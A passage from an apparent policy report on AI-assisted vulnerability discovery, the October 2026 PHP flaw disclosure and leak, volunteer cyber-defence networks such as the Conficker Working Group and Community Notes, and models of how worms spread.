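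The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, published its own timeline afterwards. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) and @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* relay it in Japanese. The table adds two events from other accounts. *The Hackening*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, described how his company learned of the flaws. Mondaq's *Be Prepared* (2026) includes Amazon's report of an early attack.

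| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices signs of the first flaw while fixing faults from an outside audit; work on a repair stalls |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit |
| 11 August | Calif reports that attackers could exploit the flaw; OpenAI reports the same cause that day |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security firm that Google owns, reports another line of attack |
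| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further one |
| 16 October | Chainguard hears that a PHP fix is coming and finds the flaw itself that night |
| 17 October | Amazon detects an attempted attack on a decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP gives public notice of a critical release and brings it forward by a day |
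| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired versions of PHP |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the official fixes |

The discoveries were less independent than the number of finders suggests. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that Calif was a founding partner in Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for repairing open-source software, and used OpenAI's tools. Wiz worked separately but also used models from OpenAI and Google. Chainguard knew that PHP had a serious flaw, though not what it was, and found it using only a frontier model and a short, general instruction. That suggests Rescorla's *r* was high by October. A criminal who heard the same rumour could have tried the same method.

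The repair took 71 days from the first report to release, because it required large changes to the core of PHP that could break other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation's developers had already considered several repairs after 2024, each with drawbacks, and tried to agree on one. Nobody had shown that an attack was possible, so they put more obvious problems first. The Foundation has since called the delay an organisational failure. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, is its only full-time employee, alongside 14 mostly part-time contractors.

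The leak appears to have begun with a misunderstanding. A self-employed consultant posted the catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News to alert other PHP users. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant apologises and says a contact had told them there was no embargo. Other people also spread the news, some with the wrong release time or a false severity score of 10.

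According to the Foundation's timeline, PHP brought the release of the fix forward before Calif's video appeared, when the Foundation knew of no leaked technical details. The timeline doesn't support the claim in IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* that a leaked attack tool forced the early release. Akamai says an independent researcher published a working demonstration before the official fix, so attackers may well have had an attack tool by then, even if it wasn't the reason for the change of date.

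Chainguard's early release caused the most argument. Like Linux distributors, the company had received the patches in advance so that it could prepare, but it published more than six hours before the agreed time. Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, a Romanian account based on Politico's reporting, says this set off the chain reaction, but the catalogue numbers had been public for almost 17 hours by then. The release was deliberate, although it was described as an accident in one Tom's Hardware report. Lorenc says he published because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Other participants dispute his evidence, and he calls the amount of proof needed for such a decision a grey area.

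The Foundation objected that attackers could now compare Chainguard's repaired program with the old one while most users still had no fix. Anthropic's Windows test makes this objection stronger than it would have been a few years ago, since a capable model can make substantial progress on an attack in six hours. Amazon's decoy gives Lorenc some support, but one attempted attack is weak evidence for exposing everyone else.

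Barron said nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix came out. Amazon's finding and Cloudflare's account of "early attacks" that morning seem to contradict her. All three accounts could be true if she meant successful break-ins, because Amazon and Cloudflare described attempts. It is still unclear how the attacker in Amazon's finding learned of the flaws during the embargo.

### Offline until the fix arrived

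PHP's public notice gave administrators 18 and a half hours to prepare. It did not describe the flaws or name the affected versions, so attackers learned little from it, but administrators couldn't tell how much danger they were in. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised readers to list every machine running PHP, find out who updates it and plan a maintenance window.

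Many organisations took systems offline rather than wait. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline. The Australian cyber agency's website, which carried the agency's advice about PHP, did too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended disconnecting any system that its owner couldn't repair immediately.

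The official release covered the four versions that PHP still supports. Distributors had already received the patches, so many could offer updates promptly. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) shows that its security team also published minimal fixes for three retired versions, although some reports said older versions would get no official fix. The fixes for retired versions were source code, so users had to build PHP themselves or find someone to do it. Version 7.3 and earlier received no fix.

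Volunteers and site owners filled some of the gaps. Many administrators install PHP from a repository that one volunteer, known as Remi, maintains. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) relayed a warning that the repository would have no updates that day, but Remi prepared them after all. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, went offline when it saw attacks. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said its staff used Claude to write fixes for their older PHP versions, tested them with simulated attacks run by local models, and were back online by the next day. Cloudflare gave all its customers, including non-paying ones, rules that block the known forms of attack.

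| Step | How people organised it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a usable attack | Several teams, partly connected | Succeeded within two weeks of the audit's start |
| Writing the fix | PHP's developers, with the finders' help | Stalled for two years, then took 71 days |
| Preparing updates | Distributors, with patches supplied in advance | Mostly ready on the day |
| Keeping the secret | Everyone who knew, by agreement | Failed in at least three places |
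| Temporary protection | Each site owner, with help from network companies | Fast, but took useful sites offline |
| Installing the fix | Each owner or hosting company | Incomplete a month later |

Safety failed where it depended on everyone involved. One person could leak the numbers, one company could publish early, and nobody could install the PHP fix on every machine that needed it. Central coordination still helped a great deal, because without it distributors would have started packaging the fix only after attackers could read it.

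On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) cited data from Censys, a company that scans the internet, showing that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers still had no fix. If that is right, the half-life of unfixed servers was longer than 29 days, even after warnings from several governments. But the count is uncertain, because Akamai's estimates range from two million to just over five million exposed machines. Outside scans can also misjudge both fixed and unfixed servers, because version numbers proved unreliable.

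### How much damage followed

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the danger from them was exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and its weights had been public for over a month, but he saw little evidence that much had changed. He thought that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk.

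The Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes a later month that some security experts called Black October. It lists PHP2Shell, a criminal whose AI agents had broken into more than 100 companies, and an attacker who had used an AI tool against hundreds of organisations. It also cites Google's finding that the monthly number of published flaws had doubled during the year, and reports fears that AI-assisted hackers could disable large parts of the internet.

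These events belong to three different categories.

| | PHP | Other reports in October |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed flaws | Two on 21 October, and 18 more that PHP had repaired by 19 November | More than 1,400 in one Microsoft update |
| Attempted attacks | Millions, by Cloudflare's count | Hundreds of organisations targeted with one AI tool |
| Reported break-ins | A handful by about 11 November, with more reported later | More than 100 companies, by one criminal |

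Disclosed flaws are poor evidence of harm, because defenders found many of them and had fixes ready. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically used only 5 or 6 per cent of flaws, and that he sees no sign of the share growing. Even so, if disclosed flaws double and the share stays the same, attackers will use twice as many.

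The number of attempted attacks can also mislead, because many attempts fail. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 says many of the PHP attack programs in circulation were clearly generated with AI by people who lacked the expertise to make them work. An attacker also needs to know how the target's copy of PHP uses memory, which is hard to discover from outside without crashing it. Three weeks after the fix, there were few confirmed break-ins, and most were on Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet.

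Worse attacks had been reported by 19 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* reports campaigns against Check Point's security gateways, going back to 30 October, in which attackers installed backdoors and destructive tools. Cybernews reports dozens of compromised firewalls and a breach of a network affiliated with the US government, which investigators suspect hackers linked to China carried out. These intrusions are serious but still far short of the mass takeover of websites that some experts had predicted.

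Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted that he was nervous about it. He expects an expensive and difficult change in how people work with software, and conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for it. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Epoch AI experiment, for instance, a criminal would still have had to get Firefox users to visit the web page.

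By late November the evidence supported Lambert's narrower claim that open models as strong as GLM-5.3 had not caused a general collapse, but not yet the larger claim that they are manageable. A month is a short test when fixes have half-lives of up to a year, and the Check Point campaigns began on the day Lambert published his reply. A weakness of the Black October reading is that the reports about PHP don't establish that attackers needed an open-weight model, since the attackers had a leaked demonstration and the fix itself to work from.

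In *PHP vulnerabilities*, the columnist Lee calls the episode the defenders' greatest victory so far in the new age of AI security, because criminals might have found the flaws first. Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that nobody could have exploited the flaws without AI, so they would have stayed harmless. Both arguments concern Rescorla's *r*, which may have been close to zero for these flaws before 2026. Lee has the better case, because by October criminals could use AI too, and leaving the flaws alone would have been risky.

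### Ways to close the gap

Ament and colleagues want developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would remove the part of the gap that GLM-5.3 used against Firefox. It helps less once the fixed program is released, because AI models are getting better at recovering readable code from machine code, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. Keeping fixes private also reduces the public review that open-source projects rely on.

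Chainguard (2026) relies on embargoes in its own Athena coalition, so its early release of the PHP fix matters beyond this case. If each recipient may decide when the evidence justifies breaking an embargo, the least patient one sets the release date for everyone. PHP's notice had said the project would release early if details leaked or attacks began. Leaving that decision to the project, and giving recipients a quick way to send it evidence, would be more workable than hoping that dozens of companies agree.

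Faster releases shorten the wait between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so a fix published at a random moment waits three and a half days on average for the next release, longer than the 12 to 48 hours GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues suggest moving fixes from test versions to the main release more quickly, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

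Testing patches less means more broken updates. Daniel says most businesses used to test patches exhaustively because they tolerated no risk of breaking anything, but no longer have the time. Suppose a patch has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million failure, and waiting a week to test it adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a $50 million attack. The expected cost is $10,000 for installing it immediately and $50,000 for waiting, even if the test would have caught every fault. The answer could be different for a hospital, where a failed update might stop treatment.

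Automatic installation removes the owner's delay, and Daniel advises small organisations to accept their suppliers' updates as fast as they can. But it can't protect software that no longer receives fixes. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions past the end of their support. thezvi quotes a survey of 7.2 million leading PHP sites, which found that 46 per cent of those that reveal their version were running unsupported ones. By either figure, many owners would have to upgrade first, and an upgrade may break a ten-year-old website that nobody maintains.

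Owners of those machines can limit what an attacker reaches. Daniel Card, a security consultant, recommends using layers of protection, so that a single flaw is of little use to an attacker, and keeping administration pages off the public internet. The second measure needs no patch, early warning or AI model, and it would have blocked the route used in most of the PHP break-ins that investigators had confirmed by mid-November.

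## Volunteer networks that form in an emergency

The volunteer who prepared patched versions of PHP in October 2026 could help quickly because administrators already installed software from his repository. In other emergencies, people with no prior role have had to find one another, divide the work and persuade someone to act on the results.

### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, and began to spread on 21 November. One security firm estimated in January 2009 that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch. The computers it infected formed a botnet, a network that one person can control remotely.

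The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reconstructs the response to the Conficker worm from interviews with 15 participants. Every day the worm generated 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for new instructions, so its author had to own only one of them. Researchers took the code apart, worked out the lists in advance and began registering the addresses themselves, one by one and at their own expense.

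The job soon became too big for individuals. In late January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, the company that ran addresses ending in .biz, to block them in bulk. Neustar asked ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses worldwide, to waive its fees, and ICANN agreed. Antivirus companies, academics and other registries (the organisations that run each address ending) joined a mailing list. Many of the members already knew each other, and they chose their leaders after a conference in Atlanta that happened to take place in early February. By 12 February, 12 weeks after the worm appeared, the group had registered every address it would try for the next ten days.

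About a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus. They couldn't give orders, because members who disliked a task could leave. Participants thought this informality kept rival companies in the group, but it also left nobody clearly responsible for checking the lists.

Checking mattered because a single missed address could make the whole effort fail. If the volunteers handled each address correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, they would have a 97.5 per cent chance of getting through a day without a mistake, but only a 47 per cent chance of getting through a 30-day month. In March 2009 they missed two or three addresses, and some infected computers downloaded a new version, Conficker C, which eventually reached nearly a million computers.

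From 1 April, Conficker C generated 50,000 addresses a day under the country endings of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. ICANN contacted the national registries, and most agreed to help, although a few said blocking the addresses would break their countries' rules. The group blocked the whole list on 1 April. But infected computers could also pass updates directly to one another, and about a week later the worm's author used that route to install a fake antivirus program.

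Members were most disappointed by their failure to clean the infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million machines still carried its early versions. The group could reach a few registries that controlled millions of addresses but not the millions of computer owners, many of whom used pirated copies of Windows and avoided updates.

Most of those interviewed believed they had prevented a major attack, but they were judging their own work, and nobody knows whether the botnet's author ever planned one. The Rendon Group notes that the author did not seem to have tried very hard. There is better evidence that the volunteers kept the author from using web addresses to control most of the botnet.

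### WannaCry's kill switch

On Friday 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who writes as MalwareTech, was on holiday that week. He recounts in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. and found reports of hospitals across Britain losing their systems. By then the worm had been spreading for more than five hours.

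A friend sent him a copy of WannaCry. When he ran it on a test machine, it tried to contact an address that nobody owned, so he registered the address. He routinely did this to count infections, and had registered several thousand in the previous year. WannaCry was built to quit if the address answered, so new infections no longer encrypted files or spread.

Hutchins thinks the worm's developers were trying to detect researchers. Some test systems answer every request, even one for an address that doesn't exist, so an answer would suggest that somebody was studying the program. Once Hutchins owned the address, every copy that could reach it got an answer and shut down, as it would have on one of those test systems.

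He found this out only that evening, after an employee had wrongly told him that the registration had triggered the encryption. He had unknowingly taken a risk, because another worm might have treated an answer from that address as a signal to attack.

Luck played a smaller part than the story suggests. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers register such addresses so often that one of them was bound to register this one too. Registering it was a best-shot task that anyone could do without asking permission. But Hutchins relied on others for much of the rest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran the service on which he saw the first reports, and made sure nobody mistook his servers for the criminals'. The FBI and the Shadowserver Foundation helped warn victims abroad.

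The success was also fragile. Attackers used a botnet to flood the address with traffic, which could have knocked it offline and let the worm start spreading again. Hutchins warned that the worm's creators could simply remove the check. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that used a different address, which Check Point registered. Only Microsoft's patch, available since March, fixed the flaw that the worm exploited.

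### Two security networks in the pandemic

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, criminals sent emails and built websites that exploited people's fear of the disease, and hospitals needed their computers to keep working. Two volunteer networks formed within days of each other, with different rules for joining.

The CTI (cyber threat intelligence) League began on 14 March with two people. Menn (2020) reported for Reuters that it soon had nearly 400 members, including senior staff at Microsoft and Amazon. After five weeks it had more than 1,400 in 76 countries, according to its first report, CTI League (2020). Its managers vetted everyone who joined. About 10 per cent of the members worked for governments and 6 per cent for national computer emergency teams, so a volunteer who found a problem could often pass it to someone with the authority to act.

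In its first month the League asked internet companies to take down 2,833 items, nearly all of them malicious web addresses. It also found more than 2,000 weaknesses in the systems of hospitals and their suppliers. Many of the first weaknesses it reported were flaws from 2019 in remote-access software, which the makers had already patched. The volunteers therefore helped with the slowest step in software defence by telling owners that they had not installed a fix.

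It is harder to say how much this achieved. A summary on the CTI League website says the group helped take down 2,833 items, but the group's report counts only takedown requests and doesn't say how many hospitals repaired the weaknesses.

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition let anyone join. Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos started it on 19 March 2020, and within three months it had over 4,000 members. It published a list of malicious web addresses for anyone to block. Sophos AI's *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) explains that collecting addresses suited people who had little time and might leave at any time, whereas helping the police catch criminals would not have. The founders took two months to settle on a workable structure.

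*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that 47 of the 738 people who could add addresses through the coalition's main sharing platform did so, and ten of them supplied 90 per cent of the total. Only about 5 per cent of the addresses from that platform reached the published list, most of which came from security companies.

The volunteers' contributions disappeared because of how the coalition checked them. The coalition normally added an address straight to the list only if at least ten existing scanners had flagged it as malicious. This kept innocent websites off the list, but also excluded most of the new threats the coalition had formed to find. Addresses with words related to COVID-19 made up 2.6 per cent of the list, fewer than those containing "whatsapp". In June, the coalition introduced a tool for members to check addresses themselves, but most members had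 already lost interest.

The list still had some value. Other defences had acted first against 58.4 per cent of its addresses, but against only 25.1 per cent of those related to COVID-19. Quad9, a free service that stops its users from reaching dangerous websites, had at one point been blocking only 30 per cent of the listed addresses, but blocked almost all of them after adopting the list in May. Sophos AI credits the list with more than 10 million blocked visits through Quad9. Some of those visits might have failed anyway, but listing most of the addresses would have protected nobody if no company had been willing to block them.

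### Printing medical equipment

Other volunteers made physical equipment. In March 2020 a hospital in Chiari, in northern Italy, ran short of a small valve for oxygen masks, and the supplier couldn't deliver in time. Engineers from Isinnova, a local company, copied the valve with a 3D printer, tested it at the hospital and produced about 100 within days. They then published a design for a part that turned a snorkelling mask into a breathing mask. They warned that it had no medical certification and that patients would have to sign a form accepting this.

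Around the world, hobbyists printed plastic face shields in much larger numbers. Thousands of people could make copies of a single good design at home. But checking the design did not guarantee the quality of every copy, because printers and plastics differ, and rough printed surfaces can be hard to disinfect. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration issued an emergency authorisation for face shields, and the National Institutes of Health ran an online collection of designs that marked which ones clinicians had reviewed. Hospitals still had to decide whether to accept shields from strangers.

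Ventilators were much harder for volunteers to make. A hospital can throw away a poor face shield, but a ventilator that fails can kill a patient, and a volunteer team can't easily prove that its machine will run for weeks. Britain's emergency programme got most of its ventilators from manufacturers that expanded production of existing designs or adapted them. Volunteers were most useful for making simple parts that a hospital could inspect before use.

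### Community Notes

Community Notes, the system of corrections on X that Buterin praised, runs all the time instead of forming for each emergency. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then picks out notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

In a simplified version, the algorithm predicts each rating as:

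*m* + *a* + *q* + *v* × *w*

Here *m* is the average rating, *a* is how generous this rater tends to be, *q* is the note's general helpfulness, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is how far the note appeals to one side. The algorithm learns these values from past ratings. It then compares *q* with a threshold to decide whether to show the note.

Suppose left-leaning raters have a *v* of −1, right-leaning raters have a *v* of +1, and *m* + *a* is 0.4 for everybody. If right-leaning raters give a note 1 and left-leaning raters give it 0, the values that fit are *w* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1. The note's score stays at 0.1 even if 90 of its 100 raters lean right and give it 1. If both sides give another note 0.9, its *w* is 0 and its *q* is 0.5.

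The algorithm also pulls *q* towards zero until enough people have rated the note. If this pull has the weight of five ratings, a note whose *q* should be 0.5 gets 0.25 after five ratings and 0.45 after 45. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that late notes therefore have two disadvantages, since fewer people see them and the algorithm gives them a lower score.

Most Community Notes are never shown to the public. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, found that 10.4 per cent of human-written notes reached the public, counting only notes with at least ten ratings or a final verdict. More than half of all undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings. If that is also true of human-written notes alone, only about one in 20 of them reaches the public.

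Some of this caution is useful, because a wrong note could mislead millions of people. But waiting for agreement gives a false post time to spread. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. The effect on a post's total spread depends on how many reposts are still to come. If half of the remaining reposts happen every six hours, a 46 per cent reduction would prevent 33 per cent of all reposts if the note appears after three hours, 12 per cent after 12 hours, and 3 per cent after a day.

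AI writers joined X's Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Anyone can build one, but it must pass quality tests before its notes go to raters. It can submit more notes if raters like its earlier ones. Only people may rate notes, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its AI model Grok writes a draft and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

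A year after the first AI writer joined, X was showing 86 per cent more notes a day. In June 2026, one AI writer run by X's own team wrote 52 per cent of the notes X showed, while using 22 per cent of the volunteers' ratings. It used so few partly because it withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. Of the posts with a public note, 42 per cent had only AI-written ones. Miller and colleagues infer that AI covers posts people would have left alone, but some volunteers may have stopped writing because an AI note was already there.

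Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Readers of all political leanings rated its notes higher on average than human notes. Yet only 13 per cent of its notes reached the public, compared with 18 per cent of human notes on the same posts. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts that received both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes had arrived first. X's own writer was much faster by June 2026. It submitted the first note that stayed up on 60 per cent of the posts where it competed with other writers.

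The AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest their AI writer works best when it has authoritative sources to cite. A new deepfake may have none because nobody has investigated it yet. Writing notes faster will therefore help less against deepfakes than against familiar false claims about vaccines.

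AI has also left fewer volunteer ratings for each note, much as it has left software maintainers with more reports than they can assess. X publishes the algorithm and its data, but only X can put a note under a post, so the volunteers could not carry on if the company closed the programme.

### What the successful groups had in common

An improvised defence seems likely to work better when everyone can see the threat, people can divide the task, they trust the channel they use, and they have access to the place where action takes effect.

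| Effort | Visible threat | Task people can divide | Trusted channel | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Conficker's addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it weakened as the group grew | Registries and ICANN | Mostly worked |
| Cleaning infected computers | Not to many owners | Yes | Not with owners | Very little | Failed |
| Stopping WannaCry | Yes | One person was enough | Yes | Open to anyone | Stopped one version |
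| CTI League | Yes | Yes | Yes, members were vetted | Through members in government and industry | Many warnings, unknown number of repairs |
| Cyber Threat Coalition | Yes, but its focus drifted | Yes | Partly, anyone could join | Quad9 and security companies | Modest benefit |
| Printing face shields | Yes | Yes | Varied | Hospitals and regulators | Worked for simple items |
| Community Notes | People disagree about it | Yes | The algorithm replaces personal trust | X | Helps when a note appears early |

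Access to the systems that need changing best explains why these networks succeed or fail. The Conficker group had much the same members and fought the same worm in both of its tasks, but it succeeded only at the task that a few cooperative organisations could carry out for everyone. The events of 2026 fit this pattern. Hugging Face could investigate its break-in with an open model because it controlled its own machines, while PHP's volunteers could prepare fixes but not install them on other people's servers.

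Dividing the task among many volunteers matters less than it seems. One person stopped the first version of WannaCry, and ten people did most of the volunteer work in the 4,000-member Cyber Threat Coalition. Large numbers help mainly when there is a lot of routine work and someone can check it quickly. The coalition met most of the four conditions but still wasted most of its members' contributions, so fast quality control should be a fifth condition.

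Trust is the hardest condition to create quickly. The CTI League could vet its members, which gave it something like the clear boundaries Ostrom found in lasting groups. Community Notes is designed to work without personal trust by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. That works for a public note, but it would be a poor way to share details of an unpatched hospital system.

These cases probably make volunteers look more effective than they are, because successful groups write reports and attract researchers, while a group that collapses in its first week may leave no record.

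### After the emergency

The volunteers grew tired even when they were winning. When The Rendon Group asked the Conficker participants what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort. Blocking had to continue every day for as long as infected computers remained, and some national registries eventually said they would stop blocking Conficker C's addresses. Several participants thought two or three paid staff could have handled the daily checks, leaving the specialist work to the volunteers. One believed that Zeus, another piece of malicious software, had spread so widely because everyone was busy with Conficker.

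The pandemic groups had the opposite problem, because their members lost interest before the threat faded. By July 2020 the Cyber Threat Coalition's public channels had fewer than ten messages a day. Its founder still hoped to turn it into a permanent organisation, but in February 2021 it said it was in "low battery mode".

Money can run out even sooner. In late 2008 the security company FireEye and its partners registered the addresses from which the Srizbi botnet received orders. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and the criminals took back control. The Conficker group remembered this when it asked ICANN to waive its fees.

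**Infiltration** becomes harder to prevent as a group grows. By late March 2009 the Conficker mailing list had at least 300 members, and some of them feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group moved sensitive work to smaller lists, which protected its secrets but left even some leaders without a full view of the effort. Keeping membership small can also leave out useful people, and at least one such researcher stayed outside for weeks because nobody had invited him.

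Mistakes can harm innocent people. The Conficker group shut down a few legitimate websites whose addresses happened to match the worm's list, though it restored them quickly. Owners of legitimate sites on the Cyber Threat Coalition's list had to join its chat rooms to ask for removal. The CTI League took a bigger risk in April 2020, when it began tracking disinformation. Its examples of disinformation included calls for protests against lockdowns as well as false claims about 5G masts. Volunteers with direct contacts in the police can easily go too far when they treat a political rally as a threat.

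Some defenders want to go further and enter infected computers to clean them. Neustar's Rodney Joffe, who led the Conficker group for part of its existence, complained that laws against running programs on other people's machines stopped researchers from releasing the equivalent of a vaccine. Such a release was the only measure that might have fixed the group's biggest failure. But Conficker had infected computers connected to hospital equipment, and a volunteer cleaning one from another country could not know whether a patient was attached to the equipment.

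## Harms that spread faster than a scattered response

The volunteers who fought Conficker had 12 weeks to catch up with the worm, partly because its author did little with it. Other harms don't allow that much time. A computer worm or an infectious disease spreads faster the more copies of it there are, so the damage depends on how quickly people respond compared with how quickly the harm doubles.

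### The arithmetic of reaction

If a harm doubles every *d* days and the response begins after *r* days, the number of cases has by then grown by a factor of:

2^(*r*/*d*)

COVID-19 cases doubled about every three days in many cities in March 2020. At that rate, by the time a response begins 30 days later, there are about 1,000 cases for every case at the start. After 100 days, a single case would become about 11 billion, more than the world's population. A real outbreak slows long before then, because it runs out of people to infect or people change their behaviour, but a response that began after 100 days would still come after most of the damage was done.

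Handing work from one group to another delays the response while cases multiply. Suppose one group must notice the threat, a second identify it, a third warn others and a fourth act. If each takes a week and they work in turn, the response begins after 28 days, when there are about 645 times as many cases as at the start. If all four could work at once, it would begin after a week, when there would be five times as many as at the start.

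Defenders can also slow the spread. If cases double every six days instead of every three, they take 30 days instead of 15 to grow 32-fold, which gives defenders twice as long to respond. Slowing the spread has an advantage over reacting sooner, because some measures that slow it work before anyone knows what the threat is.

### Internet worms

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours through a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The usual estimate of its doubling time is 37 minutes. Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. It doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached about 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, which left little time for anyone to read a warning and respond.

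Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, published in 2003, simulated how fast defenders would have to react. In their model, an infected machine tries *k* random addresses a second, and *N* of the 2^32 possible internet addresses belong to vulnerable machines. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine therefore finds new victims at a rate of:

*k* × *N*/2^32

If there are 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine tries ten addresses a second, it infects a new one about every 20 minutes. Defenders who block the addresses of infected machines must block each one within that time, before it passes the worm on. Defenders who filter out the worm's code have about two hours, because a single description of the code stops every copy. If the worm tries addresses ten times as fast, keeping infections to 10 per cent requires blocking addresses within three minutes or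 filtering within 18 minutes.

These times assume that everyone takes part. Moore and colleagues then tested what happens when only some networks filter, and they start two hours after the worm's release.

| Who filters the worm | Vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Less than 1% |
| Three-quarters of networks, protecting only their own customers | More than 25% |
| The 20 largest internet providers | Less than half |
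| The 40 largest internet providers | Less than 5% |

In another test, 100 large providers contained worms better than more than 5,000 networks that each protected only their own customers. The large providers carry other people's traffic, so their filters also protect networks that do nothing. But however quickly they reacted, a worm ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18 per cent of machines. It spread through the 0.3 per cent of routes between networks that they did not cover, just as an attacker in any weakest-link task gets through at the least defended point.

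The simulations leave out worms that keep changing their own code, which would escape filters looking for one fixed pattern, and worms with a list of targets, which would not waste time on random addresses.

Moore and colleagues did not expect patches to help during an outbreak. Most owners took 16 days to fix the Code Red flaw, and thousands had not done so after six weeks. They also doubted that organisations would trust a central authority to install updates on their machines automatically.

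Many organisations now trust their suppliers with this. Microsoft has turned on the Windows firewall by default since 2004, many internet providers block channels that old worms used, and Windows patches reach 90 per cent of enrolled devices in about a week. At Code Red's rate, a week is still long enough for more than 270 doublings, so automatic updates help mainly when they arrive before the worm. In Moore and colleagues' formula, patching 90 per cent of vulnerable machines beforehand makes a worm spread ten times more slowly. Code Red would then double about every six hours, which gives people time to act, but Slammer would still double every 85 seconds, too fast for people to respond.

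### Worms that spread through software packages

Automatic downloads can also carry a worm. Shai-Hulud spreads through npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. It steals a developer's publishing credentials, adds itself to the packages that developer maintains, and infects other developers who install them. Each stolen account gives it access to more packages, so it doesn't have to guess network addresses to spread.

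The first wave of the Shai-Hulud worm infected more than 180 npm packages in September 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack*. A later wave infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in less than a day, according to CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before*.

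Within six minutes on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* says an outside researcher discovered them after 20 minutes. By the end of the day Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions across 169 packages, many of them from other organisations. The next evening someone published the source code of the worm used in the attack. GitHub repositories stopped hosting it, but anyone who had copied it could still start a new outbreak.

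TanStack's maintainers could mark the bad versions as dangerous, but they needed npm to remove most of them. The security company Root explains that npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other software depends on.

A warning came even earlier in the ChainDrop outbreak of 4 August, but it didn't stop the attack. According to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026), the first malicious change to a component called Keyv was made at 09:02 UTC. At 09:08 the account behind the changes posted a comment warning people not to publish anything until someone had investigated. The malicious version came out at 09:35, and ten versions of related packages followed within an hour. The worm eventually reached more than 1,300 package versions with a combined two billion downloads a month, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply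 Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026).

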